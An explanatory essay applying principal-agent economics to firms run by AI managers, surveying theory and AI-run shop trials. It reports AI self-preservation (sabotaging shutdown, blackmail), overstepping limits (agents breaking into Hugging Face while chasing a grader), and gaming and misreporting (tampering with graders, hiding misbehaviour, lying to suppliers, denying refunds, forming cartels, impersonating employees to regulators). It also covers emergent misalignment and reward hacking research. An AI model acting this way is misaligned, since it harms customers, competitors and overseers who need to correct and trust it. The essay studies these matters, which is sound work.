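# Principal-agent problems in firms managed by AI systems with objectives of their own

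## Owners, managers and what changes when the manager is an AI

The principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, leaves a decision to another, the agent, who has interests of its own and whose conduct the principal cannot fully see. The standard case is shareholders and the executives who run their company, but the problem also arises between clients and brokers and between voters and officials. Economists have worked on the problem since the 1970s, nearly always with human agents in mind.

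An AI manager is an AI system with authority to allocate a firm's resources, whatever its title. The firm's owner is the principal and the system is the agent, a role that in economics can be filled by a person, a company or a machine. The system may have a private objective, meaning that its choices serve a goal other than what the owner wants. Economists know a good deal about human managers in this position, but only a few recent papers cover AI managers. These papers borrow heavily from the theory of human managers, and most have not been peer reviewed.

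### Ownership without control

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, could not be expected to guard it as closely as partners guard their own. Jensen and Meckling quote that passage at the start of *Theory of the Firm* (1976), which gave the complaint its modern form. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons (the principals) engage another (the agent) to perform a service and give the agent some authority to make decisions. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal.

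Jensen and Meckling's main example is a founder who manages a firm and enjoys some of what it buys: a pleasant office, supplies from friends, a bigger computer than the work requires. As sole owner, the founder gives up a dollar of wealth for every dollar spent this way. After selling 5 per cent of the shares, the founder gives up only 95 cents, and so spends a little more. The founder's share of the cost keeps falling as the stake shrinks. Buyers who foresee this pay less for the shares, so in the simplest version of the model the founder bears the whole loss in the firm's value. Jensen and Meckling thought it likely that perks do less harm than managers with small stakes who stop looking for profitable new ventures because new ventures are a lot of trouble.

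Jensen and Meckling count three things as agency costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the "residual loss" that remains after both. The residual loss is the value lost because the agent's choices differ from those the principal would have made with full control. "Agency costs" often refers to the residual loss alone, and that is what it means here.

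Two obstacles keep the owner from simply ordering the right conduct. One is hidden action, a choice by the agent that the principal cannot observe or prove. An owner sees the year's profit, but profit depends on luck as well as on the manager's effort. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) calls this by its textbook name, moral hazard, and distinguishes it from adverse selection, in which the agent hides what it knows. The other obstacle is that contracts are incomplete, meaning they do not say what must happen in every possible situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of a contract for the sale of peas that does not say what happens to payment if the peas are rotten. They argue that instructions to an AI system have the same kind of gaps.

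### What hidden action costs: an example

Suppose a project is worth 100 to the owner if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the manager makes an effort and 0.4 if not. Effort costs the manager the equivalent of 10. The manager has no better offer elsewhere, both sides care only about average payoffs, and pay cannot be negative.

If the owner could observe effort, the contract could simply pay the manager 10 for effort and nothing otherwise. The project would then bring in 80 on average, and the owner would keep 70. Without effort it brings in only 40, so the owner does much better by paying for effort.

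When effort is hidden, a flat wage of 10 achieves nothing, because the manager collects it either way. The owner can only pay for success. Call the bonus b. A manager who works expects 0.8b − 10, and one who does not expects 0.4b. Working is at least as attractive when

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b, which gives b ≥ 25.

If the bonus is 25 and the manager works when indifferent, expected pay is 0.8 × 25 = 20. Of that, 10 compensates the manager for effort. The other 10 is the agency rent, the amount the agent receives beyond the least it would accept, because its action is hidden. The owner therefore keeps 60 instead of 70. The rent is 10 because an idle manager would still collect the bonus four times in ten, worth 10 on average, so a working manager must be left with at least 10 after effort.

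In this case, the rent arises only if the manager's action is hidden and pay has a floor. Without the floor, the owner could pay 15 for success and collect a penalty of 10 for failure. A working manager would then expect 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10, which equals the cost of effort, while an idle one would expect nothing. The owner would be back at 70. Carlier and Davidson (2020) initially missed this point in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, writing that the theory confirms that agents will get some rents. They changed "will" to "could" after a reader pointed to a lecture model with diverging interests, imperfect monitoring and no rent.

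So far no value has been lost, because the manager works and the owner's 10 has only passed to the manager. If success is worth 40 instead of 100, effort still adds 0.4 × 40 = 16 at a cost of 10, so it is worthwhile. But paying the bonus would leave the owner with 32 − 20 = 12, compared with 16 if there is no bonus and no effort. The owner therefore offers no bonus, and the net gain of 6 from effort is lost. This loss is an agency cost in the strict sense, and a similar one occurs whenever success is worth between 25 and 50.

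### Who really decides

Owners also control managers by keeping the right to overrule them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have the formal right to elect directors but limited control over the board, which top executives may dominate.

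In their model the owner and the manager both investigate a set of possible projects. The owner learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the manager does so with probability e. An informed owner picks her own favourite, worth B. An uninformed owner approves whatever an informed manager proposes, because a project picked blindly could be much worse. The manager's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests agree. Before the cost of her own investigation, the owner expects

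E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

For illustration, if B = 100, E = 0.25, e = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the owner's informed decisions contribute 25 and the manager's proposals contribute 30. The manager in effect makes the decision in 60 per cent of cases, though the owner signs off on it.

In this model, closer supervision discourages the manager from looking for good projects, because the manager gains less from finding one when the owner overrules more often. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary policing, where everybody knows in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, and more checking improves behaviour. They also show that real authority shifts to subordinates when a superior has too many of them or too little time. When they model urgency, the owner investigates a proposal while the product's selling life runs out, and the shorter that life, the sooner she approves without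 having learned anything.

### What an AI manager changes

The 10 in the worked example represented a human manager's dislike of effort. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, point out that developers can in principle design an AI's reward so that shirking has no appeal. If the cost of effort is zero, the smallest sufficient bonus is also zero, so the manager earns no rent and the owner keeps all 80. This advantage depends on the system valuing no other use of the firm's resources. If it places a value of 10 on using the firm's computers for something else, that 10 replaces the cost of effort and the algebra is unchanged. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a working paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an AI manager whose objective includes both the firm's profit and its own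 score on an unauthorised task.

The owner then needs a way to influence the manager, usually money, which an AI manager may not value. Carlier and Davidson think this matters little to the formal models, because computing capacity can replace the wage, and the rent becomes extra capacity that the system uses for its own purposes. An owner might reasonably be less comfortable giving the system that extra capacity than paying a bonus.

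A second copy of an AI system takes only hardware, while a second competent executive takes decades to raise and train. Carlier and Davidson expect the resulting competition to hold rents down. Their argument works if each copy cares about its own position, but copies that share one private objective have little reason to underbid each other. Hadfield and Koh worry that copies make the same mistakes. Errors partly cancel out among a hundred human managers but may not among a hundred copies, whether the copies work in one firm or in many.

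Retraining looks like the largest improvement. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe incentives as a workaround for principals who have little power to change what their agents want. An employer cannot remove a manager's taste for leisure, but the operator of an AI system may be able to change its goals directly, or replace it overnight without severance pay. Both remedies require the owner to notice that something is wrong, and Hadfield and Koh stress that current training methods leave a system's goals opaque even to its builders. They also cite safety tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. These results are a reason not to assume that an AI manager can be replaced without difficulty, although they come from tests of particular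 models and do not establish how often an AI manager in a working firm would resist.

An AI manager's speed mostly makes the owner's problem worse. An owner whose manager makes thousands of decisions an hour is permanently in the position of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior. Their owner can at least reverse a subordinate's choice, while Pinter's keeps formal authority but cannot undo an allocation of computing capacity that the AI has already carried out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the practical choice as a matter of degree, in which wider permission to act means less reviewing for the owner but more that can go wrong. Aghion and Tirole argued for leaving subordinates alone because interference discourages initiative, but that reason does not apply to an AI that investigates just as hard when its owner overrules it.

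An AI manager usually has a character that another company, the developer, built to sell, which is rarely true of a human manager. Hadfield and Koh list the layers that shape it: a base model trained on text, further training towards answers that human raters prefer or that fit the developer's written principles, and system prompts, which are standing instructions that users generally do not see. A firm can often adjust the result with its own data, but it starts from goals that somebody else put there. Korinek and Balwit note that the parties who create, operate and control a system may all be different, which complicates alignment. Chains of delegation add further parties. In *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026), the wealth manager is both the client's agent and the AI system's principal, so the client's wishes reach the system through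 the wealth manager.

Researchers disagree about how much of the older theory still applies after these changes. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argued that fears of humans losing control to AI agents do not fit the large economic literature on agency failures. He placed the burden of argument on anyone who claims that AI is radically different. Carlier and Davidson replied that economists have hardly studied principals who reason less well than their agents. After searching and asking specialists in contract theory, they found only two papers that do. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts will enforce the contract. Their reply is a forum post, and an otherwise approving reader complained that it does not explain how they searched. Even so, a model in which the owner knows every action open to the agent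 cannot show that an outwitted owner is safe, which weakens Hanson's inference from the literature.

### Loyalty, social benefit and competence

Discussions of AI in business often treat three separate questions as one: whether the AI serves its owner, whether the owner's aim serves society, and whether the AI can do the job.

Korinek and Balwit distinguish between serving the owner and serving society. They call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves out race because he wants no racial bias. The program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway, so it is not directly aligned. In another, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep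 people on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarisation, and changes nothing. His system is directly aligned but not socially aligned, because it does what he wants but harms other people.

Better engineering might have helped Ted, but it would not address Mark's case, for which Korinek and Balwit look to laws, norms and other forms of governance. Solving the principal–agent problem could even make a case like Mark's worse. Aghion and Tirole remark that contracts or the law should protect employees from orders to cover up a scandal or pollute a river. Human managers may refuse such orders from an owner with bad intentions, but a perfectly obedient AI manager would carry them out.

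Competence is a separate matter. In Pinter's model, a failed debugging attempt does not count as a diversion of resources, because the AI was working on what the owner wanted. Korinek and Balwit instead treat poor execution as one way direct alignment can fail. Pinter's usage is more helpful to an owner deciding what to do next, though the owner may not be able to tell from the accounts which problem the firm has. In the worked example, a capable manager who makes no effort and a loyal manager whose best efforts add nothing both succeed four times in ten, so their records look the same. A bonus of 25 would change only the capable manager's results. The loyal manager needs more ability, but more ability in a manager with a private objective might only make that objective easier to pursue.

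## Where an AI manager's private objective comes from

Several things can lead an AI manager to pursue a goal its owner does not want. The reward used in training may leave out something the owner cares about. Training may also teach the system things its designers did not intend. Competition may favour systems that put their own spread first, and other companies may have built their own interests into the product. These causes can overlap, but they call for different remedies, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

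### What the reward leaves out

Many AI systems learn from a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do.

Suppose the owner of an online shop rewards an AI manager for sales and ignores refunds. The owner may not have thought of refunds, or may have decided that tracing each refund to the sale behind it was too much engineering work. There may be things that matter, such as whether a customer feels cheated, that no known method can score, just as some contract terms are useless because no court could verify them. The owner may also have left the gap on purpose, planning to correct the reward later.

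OpenAI ran into this problem when it rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

Human agents arrive with their own interests, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict still begins as soon as the stated reward differs from the real aim. In the shop, a pushy message that produces a sale and then a refund counts as a success for the manager, even though it is a loss for the owner.

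Law and custom also fill gaps in people's contracts. Imagine a worker who earns a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room. If a vase stands in the way, she walks around it, though her contract does not mention vases. If she broke it, a court might make her pay for the damage, her employer might dismiss her, and she would probably feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has nothing to fill the gap and will ignore the vase. Adding a rule about vases would not be enough, because the boxes might contain urgent medical equipment, or the vase might be sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult outside norms, as people do.

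AI managers are now usually built on language models, whose training text includes a great deal about honest dealing, so such a manager can probably recognise when refusing a refund is unfair. But recognising the norm does not give it a reason to comply, and the dismissal and disgrace that would harm a human manager may not harm an AI manager at all.

### When an incomplete reward does lasting damage

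An incomplete reward is not always harmful. A shop that has neglected selling may do better with a manager who thinks only of sales, at least for a while. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this benefit must eventually turn into a loss.

Suppose the manager moves employees one at a time from customer service to selling. Each move increases sales by less than the one before and costs the firm more in refunds and lost customers. The figures here are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

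| Employees moved | Added gain from sales | Added loss from refunds | Owner's running total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 12 | −11 |

The owner would stop after two or three moves. The manager makes all six, because sales rise every time.

In the general model, the owner cares about L features of the world, and the reward mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so the system can keep raising the features in its reward only by running down the others. Write U(s) for the owner's utility in state s, and C(s) ≤ 0 for the condition that resources permit that state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes utility below any level u, however low, if two conditions hold:

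- For every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one feature missing from the reward can fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for example, when each feature contributes separately to utility and to resource use, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the feature grows. The trade-offs in the table worsen in this way. The second condition explains why some incomplete rewards do little harm. If consumer law prevented the manager from cutting customer service after the third move, the owner would be 12 ahead under the same reward.

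Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but can put only two of these into the reward. Whichever two the designer picks, utility rises at first and later falls. The result concerns optimisation that continues indefinitely, so an owner cannot use it to predict how long utility will rise before it falls.

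Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies. The first is for the system to leave every feature that isn't in the reward unchanged, so that gains in the reward are real gains. Nobody knows how to enforce this when there are many such features and the owner cannot write them all down. The second is for the owner to keep changing the reward so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. They prove that this works if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people react. A fast AI manager may not meet the condition on speed.

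### What training teaches by accident

A better reward would still leave the owner unsure what the system had learned from it. Two experiments from 2025 suggest that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. Hadfield and Koh mention one answer in which the model suggested that someone having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The deception in the examples therefore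 seems to matter more than the faulty code.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways at about the same time. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations improved its behaviour in chats but left problems in tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable prevented most of the other misbehaviour.

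In both experiments the researchers deliberately taught the model the bad lesson, so the percentages do not measure how often this happens in commercial products. The results matter to firms because many adapt AI systems using their own records. A shop that trained its AI manager on conversations with its most aggressive salespeople might also teach it to behave badly in tasks other than sales.

Punishing bad behaviour can also teach a model to hide it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models continued to misbehave but hid it.

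In July 2026, AI agents pursuing a score harmed an outside company. OpenAI was testing the abilities of roughly 1,200 agents. According to Lo and Zhao's summary of reports from OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the grading worked.

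Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, quotes some of the agents' recorded reasoning. One agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond what its task was intended to cover, but continued because the task looked impossible and other agents were doing the same. Another called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused. An early agent had also passed on a mistaken account of how the grading worked, and a later agent accepted it. These agents were taking a test, so the incident cannot show how an AI manager would behave in a working firm. But the score played the same role as the sales target in the shop, and a company outside the test was harmed.

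### Selection among AI systems

AI systems with private objectives can become common even if no one gives them those objectives. If some systems devote more resources than others to copying themselves, they will be more numerous in the next generation. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies whether market prices would stop this.

In one model economy, firms use machines to produce output, and the software on each machine divides that output between new machines and goods for people. Every new machine carries a copy of the software that built it. An efficient machine builds one replacement for itself and puts the rest of its output into goods. If a copying error creates a machine that builds 1.01 replacements, and firms treat it like any other machine, its descendants double in number after about 70 generations, while the number of efficient machines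 stays constant.

Whether the altered machines take over depends on what buyers can see:

- If buyers can identify the software exactly, they can refuse to pay for machines that copy themselves too much. Firms then give those machines less electricity, and they do not outgrow the efficient ones. An efficient and stable outcome is possible.
- If buyers cannot tell machines apart, the efficient outcome is unstable. In the only stable one, machines produce nothing but machines and people consume nothing.
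- If buyers see an imperfect signal of how many machines each one produced, the only stable outcome is again the one with no consumption, however accurate the signal.

The surprising result for nearly perfect signals comes from very small errors. A machine that copies itself slightly too much gains a slight advantage and is very hard to distinguish from an efficient machine. As the error gets smaller, the market's ability to penalise it shrinks much faster than the advantage does.

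Ely and Szentes assume that people can unplug a machine but cannot rewrite its software, and that firms care only about profit. Owners who could retrain or inspect their systems would have remedies that the model rules out. The result also describes where the economy would eventually settle, which could take a very long time.

Chassang asks whether AI systems could police one another without human control. In his model, the systems run farms that grow hops or barley, and they must trade to make beer. Each system decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Systems that invest successfully win new farms, which are run under the same "constitution", a short list of written principles. Selection therefore acts on the constitutions, and those that make systems more generous to humans spread more slowly.

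Refusing to trade with selfish farms can offset this disadvantage. Suppose that generous farms give away a share s of their beer and trade only with one another, while selfish farms give nothing away. If u is the selfish share of the population, the generous farms grow faster when

(1 − s)(1 − u) > u, which gives u < (1 − s)/(2 − s).

Generous farms that give away half their beer can resist selfish rivals as long as those rivals make up less than a third of the population. Repeated mutations (changes to the constitutions) will sometimes push the selfish share above a third, and then the selfish farms win. The generous farms would need more than two thirds of the population to recover, which happens much less often. In a population of only 11 farms with very rare mutations, Chassang's formula gives the generous type a long-run share of about 0.1 per cent.

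He also ran simulations in which an OpenAI language model made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. He tested each of four starting constitutions ten times. Plain altruists give away at least half their beer and trade with everyone. Enforcers also refuse partners who do not commit to giving humans at least 40 per cent. Norm enforcers require their partners to be selective about trade as well. Pragmatic enforcers give less when a partner is selfish, and relax their trading rules when generosity in the population is low.

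| Starting constitution | Share of beer going to humans | Total beer to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

The pragmatic version did best, but generosity declined over time under all four constitutions. In the first three cases, the share going to humans averaged about 6 per cent over the last 20 rounds. As the systems revised their constitutions after each round, they weakened the principle of sharing, attached conditions to it or let notes about seeds and growth take priority over it, but they rarely deleted it. An AI manager that keeps its own working notes could lose an owner's instructions in a similar way, even if nobody copies it. Chassang used very high rates of turnover and revision to save computing costs, so the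 speed of the decline is a poor guide to real firms. His farms can also read one another's constitutions, which real trading partners usually cannot do.

One objection to the idea that competition will produce selfish AI systems is that people choose which systems to keep. *The Selfish Machine* compares this with domestication, in which breeders select for traits such as docility and obedience, and questions whether even a ruthless market would favour selfish systems. The objection has force today because companies decide which models to train and deploy, but it holds only if they can recognise the traits they want. The buyers in Ely and Szentes's model also make choices, and they miss small deviations. *The Selfish Machine* also accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

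Lo and Zhao describe a way for selection to favour helpful systems. Copies of one AI system share software and infrastructure, so they may all fail together and need people to restore them. If people mainly restore systems that have helped them, helpful systems can have an advantage even if helping slows their growth in normal times. The advantage disappears if people are poor at telling helpful systems from the rest or if the systems learn to restore themselves. It can also disappear if the people who check which systems are helpful bear the burden of checking while everyone else shares the benefit.

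Replacing bad managers will therefore improve the next generation only if the owner can identify them. Lo and Zhao also find that very strong penalties can favour systems that merely appear to comply when evaluation is imperfect.

### Other companies' interests

An AI manager may also faithfully serve someone other than the firm. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests influence a system that is supposed to work for its user. For example, the AI manager's developer might also sell cloud computing, and the manager might choose that service when a cheaper one would do.

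An outside company can influence an AI manager through its training or through the information it receives later. For example, a platform could supply data selectively to an AI manager that is comparing suppliers. Stocker and Lehr expect advertisers to become more interested in this kind of influence. If AI agents read web pages for people, advertisements aimed at human readers lose value, and advertisers may spend their money on AI development instead.

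Owners with their own technical staff and data can adapt a system and may notice hidden influence from its developer. A small firm that buys a finished product usually cannot change its underlying model and may believe it has sole control. Stocker and Lehr's essay is conceptual and does not measure how common hidden influence is. The economic motive is familiar from search engines and social media, but it does not prove that any particular AI manager favours its developer.

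An AI manager's bias could affect more than its own firm, because copies of the same system can share it. Hadfield and Koh note that a bias common to many AI buyers can distort market prices. If thousands of AI managers from one developer favoured the same supplier, prices would reflect that bias as well as what the owners needed.

A private objective of this kind should be easier to deal with in one respect, because a company is behind it. An owner who finds evidence of favouritism can complain, renegotiate or change suppliers. Retraining by the developer is less promising, because the developer benefits from the bias.

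### Objective or error?

It may be wrong to call all of this an "objective". A manager that neglects refunds might simply be bad at forecasting them, and its choices might change with the wording of its instructions. Hadfield and Koh report evidence on both sides. Several studies found that language models make choices as if maximising a consistent set of preferences, but Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute that those preferences are stable or easy to steer. On tests of economic reasoning, almost all the models did barely better than guessing at profit-maximisation problems. Those results concern older models, and current ones are much more capable, so incompetence is now a less convincing general explanation.

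Consistent mistakes do not by themselves show that an AI manager has a private objective. If a shop's AI manager made random mistakes about refunds, some would favour customers and some would favour the shop. Mistakes that always increased sales would be more suspicious, but they could also come from a faulty forecast that always underestimated refunds.

A better test is to correct the forecast and see whether the manager's decisions improve, as they should if it had made an honest error. If it ignores the correction, or finds another way to increase sales at the customers' expense after the owner blocks the first, it more likely has an objective of its own. The owner could also compare how it behaves when it has reason to believe that someone is checking and when it does not. A lack of skill should show up in both cases. These comparisons need many repeated decisions, which trials of AI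 systems running real shops could supply.

The Hugging Face incident shows signs of both an objective and a mistake. Hundreds of agents targeted the grading system and found ways around obstacles, as a system with an objective would. At least some of them were also acting on a false belief about how the grading worked, and agents facing the same opportunity disagreed about whether to take it. A system can pursue a score persistently and still be wrong about how to earn it. Correcting that mistake would make it better at pursuing the score, which might leave the owner worse off.

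## How AI systems have behaved when given a business to run

Since 2025, a few companies have given AI systems small businesses to run. Some were real, including an office shop and a café, and others were simulated. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI safety, took part in nearly all of these trials, so they share much of their design.

It helps to sort the failures into three kinds:

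- **Incompetence:** the system tried to do what the owner wanted and did it badly.
- **A badly stated goal:** the system did what its instructions asked, but the instructions left out something the owner cared about.
- **An unwanted goal:** the system gave up some of what its instructions asked for in order to pursue something else.

A manager can also end up with an objective of its own because the owner stated the goal badly, as when a shop manager is rewarded only for sales. The owner can in principle fix this by stating the goal better. But an unwanted goal that didn't come from the wording may persist however the owner rewords the instructions.

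### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the system was instructed to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The system, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

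Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It priced tungsten cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Customers also talked it into giving them discounts and free goods. One of them questioned the 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees, since nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

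At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not say what had triggered this behavior.

The business did better in a second phase. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius customer records, a web browser and a stock list with the cost of each item. It also made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius still had to check with a person before buying anything.

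Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided whether to approve financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. On some nights the two systems exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Hadfield and Koh's concern about copies repeating each other's mistakes seems to apply even to a small shop.

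Both systems remained easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. An employee named Mihir briefly became chief executive because Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how his colleagues had voted.

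Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, while its employees gradually tired of pressing for discounts. No shop continued under the old arrangement for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models. Anthropic credits much of it to the new procedures.

Reporters at the Wall Street Journal then tried to break the system in their own newsroom. To Vima, which republished the Journal's account, describes three weeks of testing that included a boardroom coup against Seymour. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the loss at more than $1,000. The reporters were trying to get free goods, so their success is better evidence about the system's security than about how the shop would do with ordinary customers.

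### A café with human staff

Within about a year, Andon Labs moved from the office refrigerator to AI-run stores and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In April 2026 it opened a boutique in San Francisco with a $100,000 budget, a three-year lease and an AI manager called Luna. That month it also opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, a system that runs on Google's Gemini.

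Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that Mona, an AI running a café in Stockholm, handles almost everything, including hiring, except making and serving the coffee. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases on a shelf for customers.

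PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks. It also reports that Mona, the AI running the café, impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

When a reporter visited the café for Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a screen on the wall showed 18,486 kronor remaining from an initial 300,000, a fall of 94 per cent in under three months. This probably exaggerates the trading losses, because the count began in mid-March, about a month before the café opened, and is likely to include setup costs. Many new cafés also lose money under human managers, and Andon Labs had no human-managed café for comparison.

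### Vending-Bench

Simulations make it easier to compare models because each can start with the same business. In Vending-Bench, a test built by Andon Labs, a model runs an imaginary vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run of the first version in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakenly treated its orders as delivered and so failed to stock the machine. It decided to close the business after about 18 simulated days, then sent emails protesting that it was still being charged fees. In its best run, the same model managed the machine well.

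The current version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the model. The model starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model's score is its average over five runs. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 took first place in July 2026 with an average of $11,181.87.

Some of the profits in these simulations come from conduct that a real owner might regret. Claude World, a website about Claude, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it bought from no one else, although it had also ordered from the supplier's competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40 per cent. In its review of the year, the model listed not paying refunds among its successful strategies.

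In the Arena version of the test, several models run competing vending machines and can email one another. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. According to Futurism, it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so.

Later models have not improved steadily:

- **Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).** Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that his company's GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an interest in the comparison, but he was citing Andon Labs' results.
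- **Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026).** Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer cartels than with earlier Claude models and none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. The model also earned less.
- **Claude Fable 5.** Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the deception returned. The model invented a lower quote from a rival distributor and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

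GPT-5.5 apparently won without cheating, so Opus 4.8's lower score doesn't establish that honesty reduces profits. Backlist relays a comment by Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, that suggests another explanation: Opus 4.8 was less able to withstand other agents trying to exploit it.

In an Arena round on 24 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. All three were buying drinks at $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3.

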